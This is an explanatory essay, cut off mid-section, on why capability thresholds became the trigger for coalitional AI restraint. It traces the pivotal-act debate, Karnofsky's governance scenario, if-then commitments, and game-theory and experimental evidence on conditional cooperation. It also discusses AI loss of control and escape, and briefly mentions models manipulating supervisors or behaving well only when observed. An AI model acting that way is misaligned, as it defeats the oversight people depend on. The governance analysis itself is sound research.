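# Why observable capability thresholds became the trigger for coalitional restraint on AI

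## From a single decisive act to restraint by many parties

Under coalitional restraint on artificial intelligence (AI), several developers or states hold back from dangerous work, each on the understanding that the others will too. The versions tried so far rely heavily on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability in an AI model that trigger a stated response, such as tighter security or a pause in development. Companies began publishing policies of this kind in 2023. As recently as 2022, many of the people most worried about an AI catastrophe were arguing over a very different plan, in which one careful project would use its own AI to stop everybody else.

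The systems at issue are frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, build them by training very large neural networks on enormous amounts of data, using specialised chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs). A model's abilities come from this training rather than from developers programming each one, so developers learn what a new model can do mostly by trying it.

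The simpler of the two main fears is misuse, in which someone with bad intentions uses a capable model to do something like design a pathogen or break into computer systems. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers never intended and becomes too capable for people to correct or switch off. Writers on this danger usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, or AI well beyond that level. Alignment is the technical problem of getting such a system to do what its developers intend.

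Suppose one company spends two extra years making its AI system safe and a second company spends none. The second company's system could still cause a catastrophe that affects everyone. If the careful company gives up on AI altogether, it leaves the field to less careful people. So any plan for avoiding catastrophe has to include an account of what stops the other projects, slows them, or makes them safe.

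### The case for a pivotal act

A pivotal act is a single large action, usually by one AI project using its own AI, that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. The idea circulated for years on the online forum LessWrong and in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, before its best-known statement appeared in *AGI Ruin* in June 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote it, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was one of the first people to write at length about AI as a threat to human survival. *AGI Ruin* is a numbered list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone, and it introduces the pivotal act near the top.

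Yudkowsky argues that the technology will spread because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. He supposes that two years after the leading project becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, followed by weaker and weaker actors. If all the powerful actors refrain together, he says, that only postpones the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely worldwide. He adds that the leaders of some large laboratories, such as Facebook AI Research, openly disdained any talk of AGI safety at the time.

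Building something weak and harmless doesn't help either. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is safe, but owning one does not prevent Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later. He argues that the first project to have AGI must therefore use it for a pivotal act, one big enough to keep the others from ever finishing theirs. His usual example is "burn all GPUs", with nanomachines that find and destroy the chips wherever they are. He says plainly that he does not advocate this. People can't respectably propose any of the pivotal acts he knows of in public, so he picked one that slightly overstates the power required and that he can disown when somebody objects.

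Yudkowsky says there is no gentler act that needs only an AI too weak to be dangerous. If people could solve the problem with abilities like those they already have, they could do it today. They can't, because the other projects don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people trying to stop them. An AI that changes this must be able to do things its makers could not have worked out for themselves, and an AI that powerful can't be safe merely because it is weak. He allows that using an AI to improve public debate would be "cool", but says it wouldn't stop any of the other projects.

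In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky uses the pivotal act mainly to show how hard alignment is. The developers must align a system capable enough to kill everyone, and they must succeed on the first try because failure would leave nobody to try again. Yudkowsky would accept an AGI that could carry out the act with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks developers are not on course to achieve even that.

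Yudkowsky argues by elimination that somebody must act alone, because weak systems don't help and joint restraint doesn't last. The elimination is the part of the argument most open to attack. He argues with some care that weak systems don't help, but he gives joint restraint only part of one numbered item, where he shows that it would have to be very thorough to be permanent. He hardly discusses whether a long delay might be worth having, or might give people time to make the restraint more thorough.

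### What Critch accepted and what he rejected

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had left Yudkowsky's institute to return to academia, had already argued against the idea in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* in April 2022. He was responding to dozens of people who had made the argument to him, many half-jokingly (a laboratory "should just melt all the chip fabs") but at least a dozen seriously. He objected to forcible acts, in which a team with AGI shuts down all other projects by hacking into their systems, wrecking their hardware, flooding the media with campaigns against them, or threatening to do such things.

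Critch lays out the argument in three steps. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it with great care. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI eventually. Therefore, the first group should use its AGI to create weapons against other groups' hardware, such as drones carrying small electromagnetic-pulse charges.

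He accepts the first step, and he accepts the second if "the group" is changed to "the world." He says what matters is whether the world allows the other projects to keep running. The conclusion then no longer follows, because a company with an advanced AI is only one of the parties that might stop them. People who draw that conclusion are assuming that technologists will have to do everything themselves.

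The rest of Critch's answer matters most for what came later. He writes that well before a company has AGI, it will probably develop other capabilities that surprise people. It can demonstrate them to neutral, influential outsiders who until then did not believe such capabilities were possible or did not find them worrying. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation, so the company no longer has to plan on doing it all by force at the last minute.

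The argument in this short passage depends on several conditions. Some capabilities must be alarming but not yet catastrophic, and they must appear early enough to leave time for a response. The company must be willing to demonstrate them, even though this might show its rivals what to aim for. Outsiders must understand what they see, have the power to act on it, and use that power to restrain AI rather than to acquire it for themselves. Critch doesn't argue for any of these conditions in detail. He says that there are many viable options for regulation but doesn't list them, and readers asked him for the list. He did specify a kind of evidence, asking the company to show what its AI could do rather than prove that it had dangerous aims, which is very hard to establish.

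Much of the post concerns the damage the plan does even if nobody carries it out. A company that intends to shut down its competitors by force has to hire people who can live with a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Other institutions notice and stop cooperating. As the company grows, its sense of "us against the world" weakens, and new employees with conventional opinions start to look like possible traitors. If the team does obtain a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it before anyone can interfere. Staff also change jobs and talk, so competing laboratories learn that the company is willing to invade their property. They fear for their safety and race harder to avoid being the ones who lose control of the future.

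A plan that makes everyone else hurry should trouble even readers who accept all of *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky argues that developers have too little time to solve alignment, and such a plan leaves them with less.

Critch thought humanity should develop means of destroying hardware in emergencies, for instance when an AGI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. But he objected to AGI developers planning and building those means themselves. He was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold the pivotal-act philosophy.

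Twelve days after *AGI Ruin* appeared, Critch replied to it with *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He quotes Yudkowsky's passage on the absence of weak pivotal acts and agrees with it, but draws the opposite conclusion. If any single act strong enough to work is bound to be dangerous, he argues, that is a good reason for no single actor to attempt one. Humanity may still need a large change of course, which Critch calls a pivotal outcome, but many institutions could each contribute part of it through what he calls a pivotal process.

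Critch's example is an "AI immune system" that makes the whole internet far more secure and uses a network of electromagnetic-pulse emitters to physically disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. If one institution imposed this on the world, it would be performing a pivotal act. Several states and companies could instead work in stages, designing and building the emitters and installing them in their own jurisdictions. Critch doesn't predict that this approach will succeed, but he thinks it is safer because it doesn't change the whole world at once. He also thinks it is easier because it doesn't keep raising alarm about people who intend to remake the world on their own, and because laboratories don't have to fill up with employees who might walk out with the AI on a thumb drive to pursue their own idea of the greater good.

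In a comment on Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence a country would face if it refused to submit its computers. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are frightening, and he thought Critch's proposal sounded milder only because it was vague.

This seems a fair criticism of the immune system, since a worldwide network that destroys suspect computers is coercive whoever installs it. But the comment does not refute Critch's other claim, that a lone company preparing such a network provokes its rivals in a way that several governments acting openly might not.

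Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, welcomed pivotal processes as an addition to the discussion but opposed making pivotal acts a shameful subject, because humanity might turn out to need one. He suggested a less destructive act, which was to use AGI to build emulations of human brains, run thousands of very fast copies of the best thinkers, and have them monitor AGI projects and intervene locally before anything went wrong. He also distinguished between reducing the harm an action might do and reducing harm overall. When the US Food and Drug Administration blocked Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the harm from faulty tests, but the lack of tests did much more harm. A process with many parties might be safer only in the first sense. Bensinger expected AGI to destroy the world within a few years of its invention if nothing pivotal happened first, and he expected the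 careful projects to be the slow ones already, so adding committees seemed suicidal to him.

Another participant in the thread attributed the disagreement to different expectations about how smoothly AI will progress. People who expect sharp jumps look for one decisive move, while people who expect smoother progress see value in many small shifts, such as getting another fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. Critch's passage about surprising capabilities fits the smoother view because it depends on there being time between the first alarming demonstration and the disaster.

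### Whether outsiders would listen

The objection that drew the most support was about politics. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, pointed to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. The world had not banned it, despite regulatory ideas and frightening demonstrations. Wentworth asked by what mechanism a demonstration of AI capabilities would lead governments to act together against AI. He thought gain-of-function research was by far the easier of the two to ban, because everybody knows what a plague is and no huge industry stands to profit from making one.

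Yudkowsky was blunter, telling Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, after which they could talk about the much harder thing. Critch conceded that he might take Yudkowsky's side of the bet if he were looking at the matter from outside the universe, but he did not think it productive to give up on mainstream institutions.

A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* argued that supporters of pivotal acts commit no fallacy and are just much more pessimistic than Critch about gathering evidence and convincing global institutions with it. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if they have no way to make the United Nations care. This seems correct, and it somewhat weakens Critch's charge of bad reasoning, because his opponents mostly knew about the alternative he had shown and thought it would not work.

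Wentworth also complained that Critch listed the drawbacks of planning a unilateral act without comparing its chances of success with those of a joint act. Wentworth estimated that aiming for the unilateral act made success several orders of magnitude more likely, even after allowing for the hostility it would arouse.

One reader asked what a team would do the day after it melted the GPUs, when every government would regard it as an enemy and factories could make more chips. To hold its position, the team would need an AI that could defeat the world's armed forces, and it would then have to govern or control those who do. Aligning an AI for all that may be no easier than aligning one completely, yet the whole appeal of the pivotal act was that it required less alignment. Wentworth agreed that melting the GPUs would not count as pivotal unless something also prevented their replacement. He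 suggested exploring propaganda or nanomachines that are very hard to eradicate, but did not present either as a realistic plan. By the end of the exchange, both routes looked nearly impossible, and each side was more certain of the obstacles to the other's route than of those to its own.

In *Intergenerational trauma impeding cooperative existential safety efforts* (2022), Critch offered an explanation for the pessimism. He drew on conversations with about a hundred people over thirty who had worried about AI before it was fashionable. Many had tried to warn respected institutions and been ignored or ridiculed, and at least thirty of them had concluded that such institutions were useless and would stay that way. Critch compared this to the fundamental attribution error, in which people attribute someone's behaviour to fixed character when circumstances explain it better. Officials who ignored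 the warnings did so when AI could do very little. As AI improves, the case becomes easier to make, and officials may respond differently to the same warnings.

Past dismissal is weak evidence about how people will respond to far stronger AI. The replies to *Intergenerational trauma* show how little other evidence there was. One commenter thought the older generation had simply learned how the world works, and cited Covid-19 as further proof. Another drew the opposite lesson from the pandemic, having found it easier than expected to get governments to listen and act somewhat more sensibly. A third feared that public opinion could shift enough for leaders to profess concern about AI risk without thinking any more clearly about it.

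The most useful reply argued that twenty years of being ignored is weak evidence about whether people will come to worry about AI in general, but stronger evidence about whether they will accept the counterintuitive parts of the case. If so, what a company chooses to demonstrate matters a good deal. People can easily grasp that a model can break into a computer network. The possibility that a model behaves well under observation while hiding other aims is one of the counterintuitive parts, and critics such as Yudkowsky see it as close to the core of the danger.

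By the following year, Wentworth thought he should lose some credit for his forecast because governments had moved at least slightly towards stopping AI development, but he still expected no ban.

### Karnofsky's company and agency

None of these exchanges described in any detail what shared restraint would look like. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, attempted a fuller description later in 2022. He imagined a company, "Magma", that has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Magma is between six months and two years ahead of everyone else. He also imagined an International AI Agency, or "IAIA", whose name is modelled on that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It could be anything from a private non-profit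 to a treaty-backed body. It tracks transformative AI projects and works to censure the dangerous ones or shut them down.

Magma faces the same dilemma that drove Yudkowsky's argument. Building and deploying its AI may cause a catastrophe, which Karnofsky calls action risk, but holding off may let someone less careful cause one, which he calls inaction risk. Karnofsky spreads the response over time and over several parties. In the first phase, before anyone has an AI that is both transformative and reliably aligned, Magma works on alignment, protects its systems against theft, and seeks agreements or even mergers with competitors so that none of them feels forced to race. It also produces evidence for others to use, such as demonstrations of AI systems exploiting security holes or manipulating their supervisors. Critch's appeal to outsiders thus becomes a standing duty of the company. Meanwhile,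 the agency monitors projects, presses companies to take precautions, and offers endorsements that help the careful ones recruit staff or obtain computing power.

A second phase begins once Magma has an AI that is powerful and safe. At this point, Yudkowsky's leading project would carry out its single decisive act. Magma instead uses its AI for many smaller tasks: patching security holes that a misaligned AI could exploit, improving alignment methods and giving them away, and helping the agency detect dangerous projects. The third phase starts when the risk from misaligned AI becomes very low everywhere.

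If milder measures fail, the agency may recommend that governments suppress dangerous AI development by any means necessary, and Karnofsky mentions cyberattack and the credible threat of military intervention. This last resort can be as coercive as anything in the pivotal-act literature, but it differs in who decides and in how many other measures people try first.

In a footnote, Karnofsky pictures the agency as a flexible body that relies mainly on informal legitimacy. It has attracted the best experts, it argues its recommendations well, and governments commonly feel they should follow those recommendations by default. It has no formal scheme under which a verifiable event X would allow or require it to take a pre-specified action Y. National legislatures might make it easier for governments to follow the agency, for instance by authorising the executive in advance to act on its formal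 advice.

An agency that relies on judgement doesn't have to define dangers years ahead, so it can respond to one that nobody foresaw. But it needs governments to trust its judgement, including those that doubt the risk or suspect the agency of serving a rival. Karnofsky's scenario avoids this difficulty by assuming, as he acknowledges, that Magma and the agency are both good actors and recognise each other as such.

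Fixed triggers were therefore not central to this first detailed picture of governance, though it includes a rough version of one. Karnofsky's examples of terms the agency might enforce include a rule that nobody may develop models of a certain capability level without passing certain safety tests, but he leaves both the level and the tests blank. He also wanted people to start working on ways to tell how dangerous an AI system is, including how powerful it is and how likely it is to be misaligned. He thought it was too early to push for an actual regulator.

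In a shorter version for general readers, Karnofsky came closer to what companies later did. People would first develop a reasonable set of tests for whether an AI system might be dangerous. The leading companies would then commit not to build or deploy a system that was dangerous according to such a test. Newer companies would feel pressure to follow, since refusing would put off employees and investors, and governments would eventually write similar principles into regulations and enforceable treaties. Karnofsky did not say what the tests should measure. By "dangerous" he chiefly meant misaligned, and he doubted that watching a system's behaviour would be enough to reveal misalignment. The companies that wrote the first responsible scaling policies in 2023 settled on the narrower question of what a model can do.

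## Why shared restraint needs a condition that everyone can check

Suppose one government thinks AI will probably become catastrophically dangerous within a few years, and another thinks this very unlikely. The first proposes that everyone pause now. The second refuses because it expects to give up useful technology for nothing. They could argue about the forecast for years, since most of the evidence that would settle it doesn't exist yet. But they may still be able to agree on what to do if the danger appears.

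METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* made this argument to AI developers in September 2023. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wanted a proposal that would appeal both to people who seek a moratorium and to people who think it is too early to worry. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presented the idea as a compromise. An if-then commitment is a promise that if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, with a delay or pause if they are not. In Karnofsky's main example, X is the ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. People who expect such a model soon can expect the promise to bring in serious safeguards soon, while those who expect it late or never can expect the promise to require little more than some tests.

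### An illustration with invented numbers

A small calculation shows why the compromise can work and how it can fail. Let p be the probability that a party assigns to dangerous AI arriving, h the harm avoided if everyone stops when it arrives, and c the party's loss from stopping. By pausing now, the party loses c whether or not dangerous AI is coming, but the pause prevents harm only if it is. The party therefore accepts a pause now only if p × h is greater than c.

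A promise to stop when the danger arrives requires no sacrifice if the danger never arrives. If p is the probability that it arrives, h is the harm that stopping would prevent, and c is what stopping would sacrifice, the promise's expected gain is p × (h − c). As long as p isn't zero, the gain is positive whenever h is greater than c, and p affects only its size.

Suppose a pause prevents a harm of h = 300 if the danger is real, and causes a loss of c = 100 either way, in any units. A sceptic puts the probability of danger, p, at 0.05, and a worried party puts it at 0.6. The expected benefit of pausing now is 15 for the sceptic and 180 for the worried party, so only the worried party thinks it justifies the loss of 100. A conditional pause, which takes effect only if the danger proves real, would then have a net benefit of 200. Its expected value is 10 for the sceptic and 120 for the worried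 party, so both should accept it.

So far the calculation assumes that everybody can tell when the danger has arrived. In practice they would rely on a test, and tests make mistakes. Let b be the miss rate, the share of dangerous cases in which the test raises no alarm, and let a be the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases in which it raises one. The expected gain from the conditional pause becomes

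p × (1 − b) × (h − c) − (1 − p) × a × c.

The first part is the gain from stopping when the danger is real and the test detects it, and the second is the loss from stopping when there is no danger. With b = 0.2 and a = 0.1, the worried party still gains 92, but the sceptic now loses 1.5 and so has no reason to sign.

| Arrangement | Sceptic (p = 0.05) | Worried party (p = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Pause now | −85 | 80 |
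| Conditional pause, perfect test | 10 | 120 |
| Conditional pause, b = 0.2, a = 0.1 | −1.5 | 92 |
| Conditional pause, cautious test (b = 0.05, a = 0.3) | −19 | 102 |
| Conditional pause, lenient test (b = 0.5, a = 0.02) | 3.1 | 59.2 |

The sceptic drops out because someone who thinks danger is rare must expect most alarms to be false. With a miss rate of b = 0.2 and a false-alarm rate of a = 0.1, an alarm raises the sceptic's probability of danger from 5 per cent to about 30 per cent. But 30 per cent of 300 is 90, which is still less than the 100 lost by stopping. The same alarm raises the worried party's probability from 60 per cent to about 92 per cent. This sceptic would stay in only if the false-alarm rate fell below about 8 per cent. A sceptic who started at 1 per cent would need it below 2 per cent.

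The last two rows show a conflict that better wording can't remove. A cautious test, which sounds the alarm early and often, suits the worried party but drives the sceptic away. A lenient test keeps the sceptic but misses so much that the worried party would prefer an immediate pause (80) to a conditional one (59). Only a more accurate test helps both. METR acknowledged this difficulty. It said the approach would have broad appeal if the evaluations were accurate enough, but warned that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch the early signs without constantly sounding false alarms.

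This calculation leaves out several things, most of which make agreement harder. It assumes both parties think the harm outweighs what they would lose by stopping. A government that believes a pause would hand the future to an enemy may disagree, and then no condition will persuade it to join. Karnofsky's version reduces this problem a little, because a developer that puts the safeguards in place can carry on, so its only burden is the safeguards themselves when they are feasible.

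The calculation also treats stopping at the alarm as equivalent to stopping earlier. If the harm comes soon after the capability appears, or a thief copies the model before anyone has tested it, h is smaller for those who wait. Setting the trigger well below the feared level gives more time to act, but to the sceptic it looks like a higher false-alarm rate. Developers also test many models. If each harmless model has a 10 per cent chance of setting off an alarm, and the errors are independent, ten such models have about a 65 per cent chance of setting off at least one.

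Both parties in the illustration accept the same figures for a and b. But real sceptics may suspect that worried people designed the test, and may estimate a higher false-alarm rate than its designers do.

Keeping the promise is also harder for the sceptic than signing it. At signing, the sceptic's expected loss from stopping for a real danger is only 5, because the sceptic doubts that the danger will appear. If it does appear, the loss is 100. It may well be more, since METR expected dangerous biological capabilities to arrive alongside very beneficial ones, such as help with medical research. The features that make the sceptic's promise easy to obtain therefore also make it weak evidence of what the sceptic will do later.

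h is the harm avoided if everyone stops. Each party might prefer to carry on while the others stop, and each knows that the others might prefer the same. A party can therefore consider the condition reasonable and still not act on it, unless it can see what the others are doing.

### Why everyone has to see the same signal

Parties to shared restraint have to find out whether the dangerous capability has arrived and whether the others are keeping their word. Economists have studied how to check conduct in detail, using repeated games, in which the same players meet repeatedly and can punish cheating later. Much of this work concerns cartels, groups of firms that agree to restrict output and keep prices high. A cartel is an unattractive model for AI safety, but its members also want to hold back together, are tempted to cheat, and have no court to enforce the deal.

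*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) considers firms that sell the same product and can all see the market price but not one another's output. A low price might mean that somebody is overproducing, or only that customers are buying less. The firms agree on a trigger price. While the market price stays above it, each produces its small agreed share. When the price falls below it, they all go back to ordinary competition for a fixed period and then restrict output again. A firm that secretly overproduces earns more today but makes the costly period of competition more likely, and with the right trigger price that risk is enough to deter overproduction.

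No firm ever cheats in this equilibrium, but price wars still happen because demand is sometimes low. The firms have to carry out the punishment even though they know weak demand is to blame, because if they excused low prices whenever they believed nobody had cheated, restraint would no longer be in each firm's interest. In one numerical example, with figures close to estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s, a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks.

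Green and Porter write that, for the scheme to work, the firms "must all observe the realization of a common variable". Each firm then knows which phase they are in, and that the others know it too.

The outcome is different when each player has only a private signal. In the lecture notes *Topics in Repeated Games*, Wolitzky (2024) explains why with a two-period game. In the first period, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player loses 1. In the second period, each chooses "good" or "bad". Each gets 3 if both choose "good", 1 if both choose "bad", and 0 if their choices differ. If both can see what happened in the first period, they can plan to choose "good" after cooperation and "bad" after a defection. A player who defects then gains 1 in the first period but loses 2 in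 the second, so both cooperate.

Now each player gets a private, slightly unreliable signal of what the other did, and the errors are unrelated. A player who sees a bad signal will put it down to error, because a partner who is following the plan doesn't defect. The partner's signal is no more likely to be bad than before, so the partner will still probably choose "good", and the player does best to do the same. Both players can work out beforehand that nobody will act on a bad signal, so both defect in the first period. Wolitzky shows that this happens however small the chance of error, as long as the signals are independent and each player has a single best choice.

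Even a very small amount of privacy in how players read a signal can disrupt their plans. Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, examined games in which the players nearly always read the signal in the same way. Plans that depend only on the last few signals survive the occasional difference, but plans in which an old signal can affect behaviour indefinitely generally don't. This is because some runs of signals leave one player convinced that all the others have moved into a different phase of the plan. Mailath and Morris see their results as underlining the importance of public communication.

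Sugaya (2012) proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation even under general private monitoring, where each player sees only its own signals of what the others have done. But Wolitzky notes that economists doubt the realism of one important family of strategies used for such results, in which players are indifferent between cooperating and defecting and choose based on irrelevant past signals. A government or a company board is unlikely to run its AI policy that way. Public signals are valuable because they make cooperation possible with rules simple enough for people to follow.

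Suppose an AI company's tests show that a new model can do something dangerous, and the company keeps the result to itself. If it stops, it does not know whether a rival with the same result would stop too. If it continues, the rival cannot tell whether the tests found no danger or the company is hiding what they found. Each has some reason to suspect the other, even if both are behaving well. Publishing a result that both accept removes much of this doubt, because both know that a response is due and each can notice if the other does not respond.

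The result of a capability test must be public and hard to reinterpret. If a party may ignore any alarm it privately considers false, the others cannot tell whether it disbelieves the alarm or is cheating. The firms in Green and Porter's model face a version of this problem when they punish one another for a fall in demand that none of them caused. The parallel is partial because their trigger suspends restraint, while a capability threshold is supposed to begin it.

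The model also needs a stable industry in which firms know one another's costs and can vary only how much they produce. Almost none of this holds in AI, where the product changes every few months and a developer has many ways to gain an advantage.

Patience is a further difficulty. Wolitzky's notes give a limit on cooperation that holds for public and private signals alike. In any equilibrium, the average gain a player could get from cheating is at most the square root of

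δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance,

where δ is the weight a player puts on the next period compared with this one, detectability measures how much cheating changes the signals, and payoff variance is how much the player's payoffs vary in the course of play. At δ = 0.9 the first term is 9, and at δ = 0.5 it is 1. Other things equal, the less patient players need cheating to be nine times as detectable before the same temptation can be kept in check. Companies that believe they are in the last lap of a race are impatient in just this sense, so they need better monitoring than ordinary competitors do.

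Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that states usually hold one another to promises through repeated dealings, which assumes that those dealings will continue. A country with a decisive lead might no longer need anybody's cooperation. Its intentions may also change once it has that power, so evidence of goodwill today is a weak guide to its behaviour then. Patell and Guest are concerned with restraint in using powerful AI, but the worry applies equally to promises about building it. The threat of future punishment is weakest close to the capabilities people fear most, which is an argument for triggers that take effect while the parties still depend on one another.

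### Experiments with a known and an unknown threshold

Members of a cartel have to punish cheats themselves, but the threat of a catastrophe beyond a known line may deter cheating without such punishment. Barrett argued in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when countries know where the line is and staying on the safe side is clearly worth it, "nature herself enforces an agreement". A country that fails to do its share brings the disaster on itself as well as everyone else.

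Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played in groups of ten. The instructions never mentioned climate change. Each student could contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each to a common project. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost a large sum. Before choosing, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

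In the basic version, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. An equal share was 15 chips, ten cheap and five expensive. If the others contributed their shares, a student who held back the five expensive chips would save €5 but lose €15 and a little of the return from the project, so a student who trusted the others had no reason to cheat. The students mainly had a coordination problem, because they had to settle on the same plan.

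In another version, the students knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. An additional expensive chip, which costs €1, then lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The chip is worth €0.15 to the student who pays for it, or €0.20 with the project's return included, and €2 to the whole group of ten. Everyone would be better off if they all paid, but each does better by leaving it to the others, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which, in theory, the students should contribute nothing.

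Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the loss. Ten of the 20 were told only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten succeeded. When the threshold was uncertain, 16 out of 20 groups contributed so little that the loss was certain, and the other four still faced at least an 80 per cent chance of it. Average contributions fell from just over 150 chips to just under 80.

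Pledges also became less reliable when the threshold was uncertain. About four in five students then gave less than they had pledged, whereas 98 per cent gave at least as much as they had pledged when the threshold was known. Their answers to a questionnaire suggest that they had begun to use proposals and pledges mainly to get others to contribute.

The theory gives a fairly sharp dividing line for how much uncertainty produces this collapse. When the threshold could lie anywhere within a range of W chips, each extra chip reduces a player's expected loss by €15/W. The chip costs €0.95 after the player's own return, so if the others are doing their part, paying is worthwhile only when W is below about 15.8.

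Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, using 500 students and five versions of the game, each with a threshold centred on 150 chips.

| Possible threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss (of 10) | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
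| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

In the 145-to-155 version, the six groups that were not certain to avoid the loss each had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding it. Widening the range by five chips on either side made the loss certain for every group. The results at the two extremes match those of the 2012 experiment exactly, which suggests that both papers include the same groups. If so, the new evidence comes from the three middle versions, with ten groups in each. That is still strong evidence about this game, because behaviour changed just where the theory predicted.

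These were single-round games, however. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) ran a ten-round game with 240 people in groups of six. Each player began with $40 and could contribute up to $4 a round. If the group missed its target, everyone lost 90 per cent of what they had left. Some groups knew that the target was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the groups that didn't know the exact target received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range to either $84–156 or $108–132.

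Groups that knew the target had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding the loss on average, against 42 per cent for groups that stayed uncertain. Uncertainty therefore lowered the chance of success considerably, but far less than in the single-round games, where groups almost always failed. Groups given the wide warning did no better, with a 38 per cent chance. The narrow warning significantly raised contributions in the second half of the game, and the chance of success rose to 61 per cent. With only ten groups per version, though, that rise could have been luck.

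Groups given the narrow warning could have made themselves completely safe by contributing $132, or $22 per member. Most aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, which left an even chance of disaster. Only two groups in ten reached $132.

### How far the results carry over to AI

The groups that cooperated in these experiments had a clear line, which was the point at which the loss actually occurred. A capability threshold, by contrast, is a line that people choose, and developers can state it precisely without anyone knowing how capable an AI system must be to cause a catastrophe. The experiments therefore don't show that writing down capability thresholds would lead AI developers to cooperate.

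Climate negotiators had already tried something similar in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, which adopted a limit of two degrees Celsius of warming and presented it as the scientific view. Scientists had proposed many different danger points, all uncertain. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, the cuts that countries then pledged virtually guaranteed that they would miss the target. A capability threshold is more like the two-degree limit than the 150 chips.

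Uncertainty about AI is also worse for cooperation. The students with an uncertain threshold knew the range and the odds. In a related experiment, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, cooperation suffered particularly badly when players did not know the odds. People have not agreed on the odds that AI becomes catastrophic at a given level, and some doubt that any level would be catastrophic.

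More encouragingly, the students cooperated just as well when they did not know how large the loss would be. Parties might therefore be able to restrain AI together without settling how bad a catastrophe would be. That inference is tentative, because every student heard the same range of possible losses and knew that even the smallest was worth avoiding. None of these experiments tested groups whose members disagreed about whether there was a threshold at all.

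The students also differed from AI developers in that they had equal resources and each student's chip counted the same. In AI, the leading developer may have the most to lose by stopping, and a single developer that refuses may be enough to cause the harm. A similar problem arose on a small scale in the two groups that failed despite knowing the threshold. In each, one person gave far less than promised, and nine others who had done their part lost their money as well.

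A chosen threshold can still help. In the 150-chip game, 56 per cent of students contributed exactly 15 chips, the obvious equal share. People who want to act together need an obvious point like this to settle on, and a published capability level with a published test might supply one even if it is somewhat arbitrary. Better tests may also narrow the uncertainty about where the danger lies as AI improves, as the mid-game warning did for Hurlstone's groups. But the surest way to find out is to get closer to the danger, and by then there may be little time left to act.

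Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when nature does not provide a believable penalty, countries have to create one by treaty. Their main example is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. Once a country is confident that most others will join, it stands to lose more from the trade restrictions than it would gain by staying out, so joining makes sense even for a government that cares little about ozone. METR's 2023 proposal had no comparable penalty. Developers would adopt it voluntarily, and they could continue development in some circumstances if others' progress made the risks unacceptable anyway.

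## Capability compared with compute, dates, harm and estimated risk as triggers

METR asked developers to make their restraint depend on what their models could do. It could instead have chosen the compute used to train a model, a date, an accident, or an estimate of the odds of catastrophe. A good trigger has to track the danger closely. People have to know its value before the harm happens, and outsiders have to be able to check it, because a signal that only one party can see is a poor basis for cooperation. A developer that wants to keep going must also find it hard to evade. Every candidate, including capability, does badly on at least one of these four tests.

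### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For an ordinary language model, it is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of adjustable values the network uses in each step and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. If N is 400 billion and D is 40 trillion, training takes about 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold of 10^26 in California's law on frontier models.

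A developer plans both figures before it begins, so it knows early whether the model will exceed a limit. The size of the training run also makes it hard to hide. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. One chip would need about 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 25,000 chips would need nearly four months. A site with that many chips uses tens of megawatts of electricity, and inspectors can find it.

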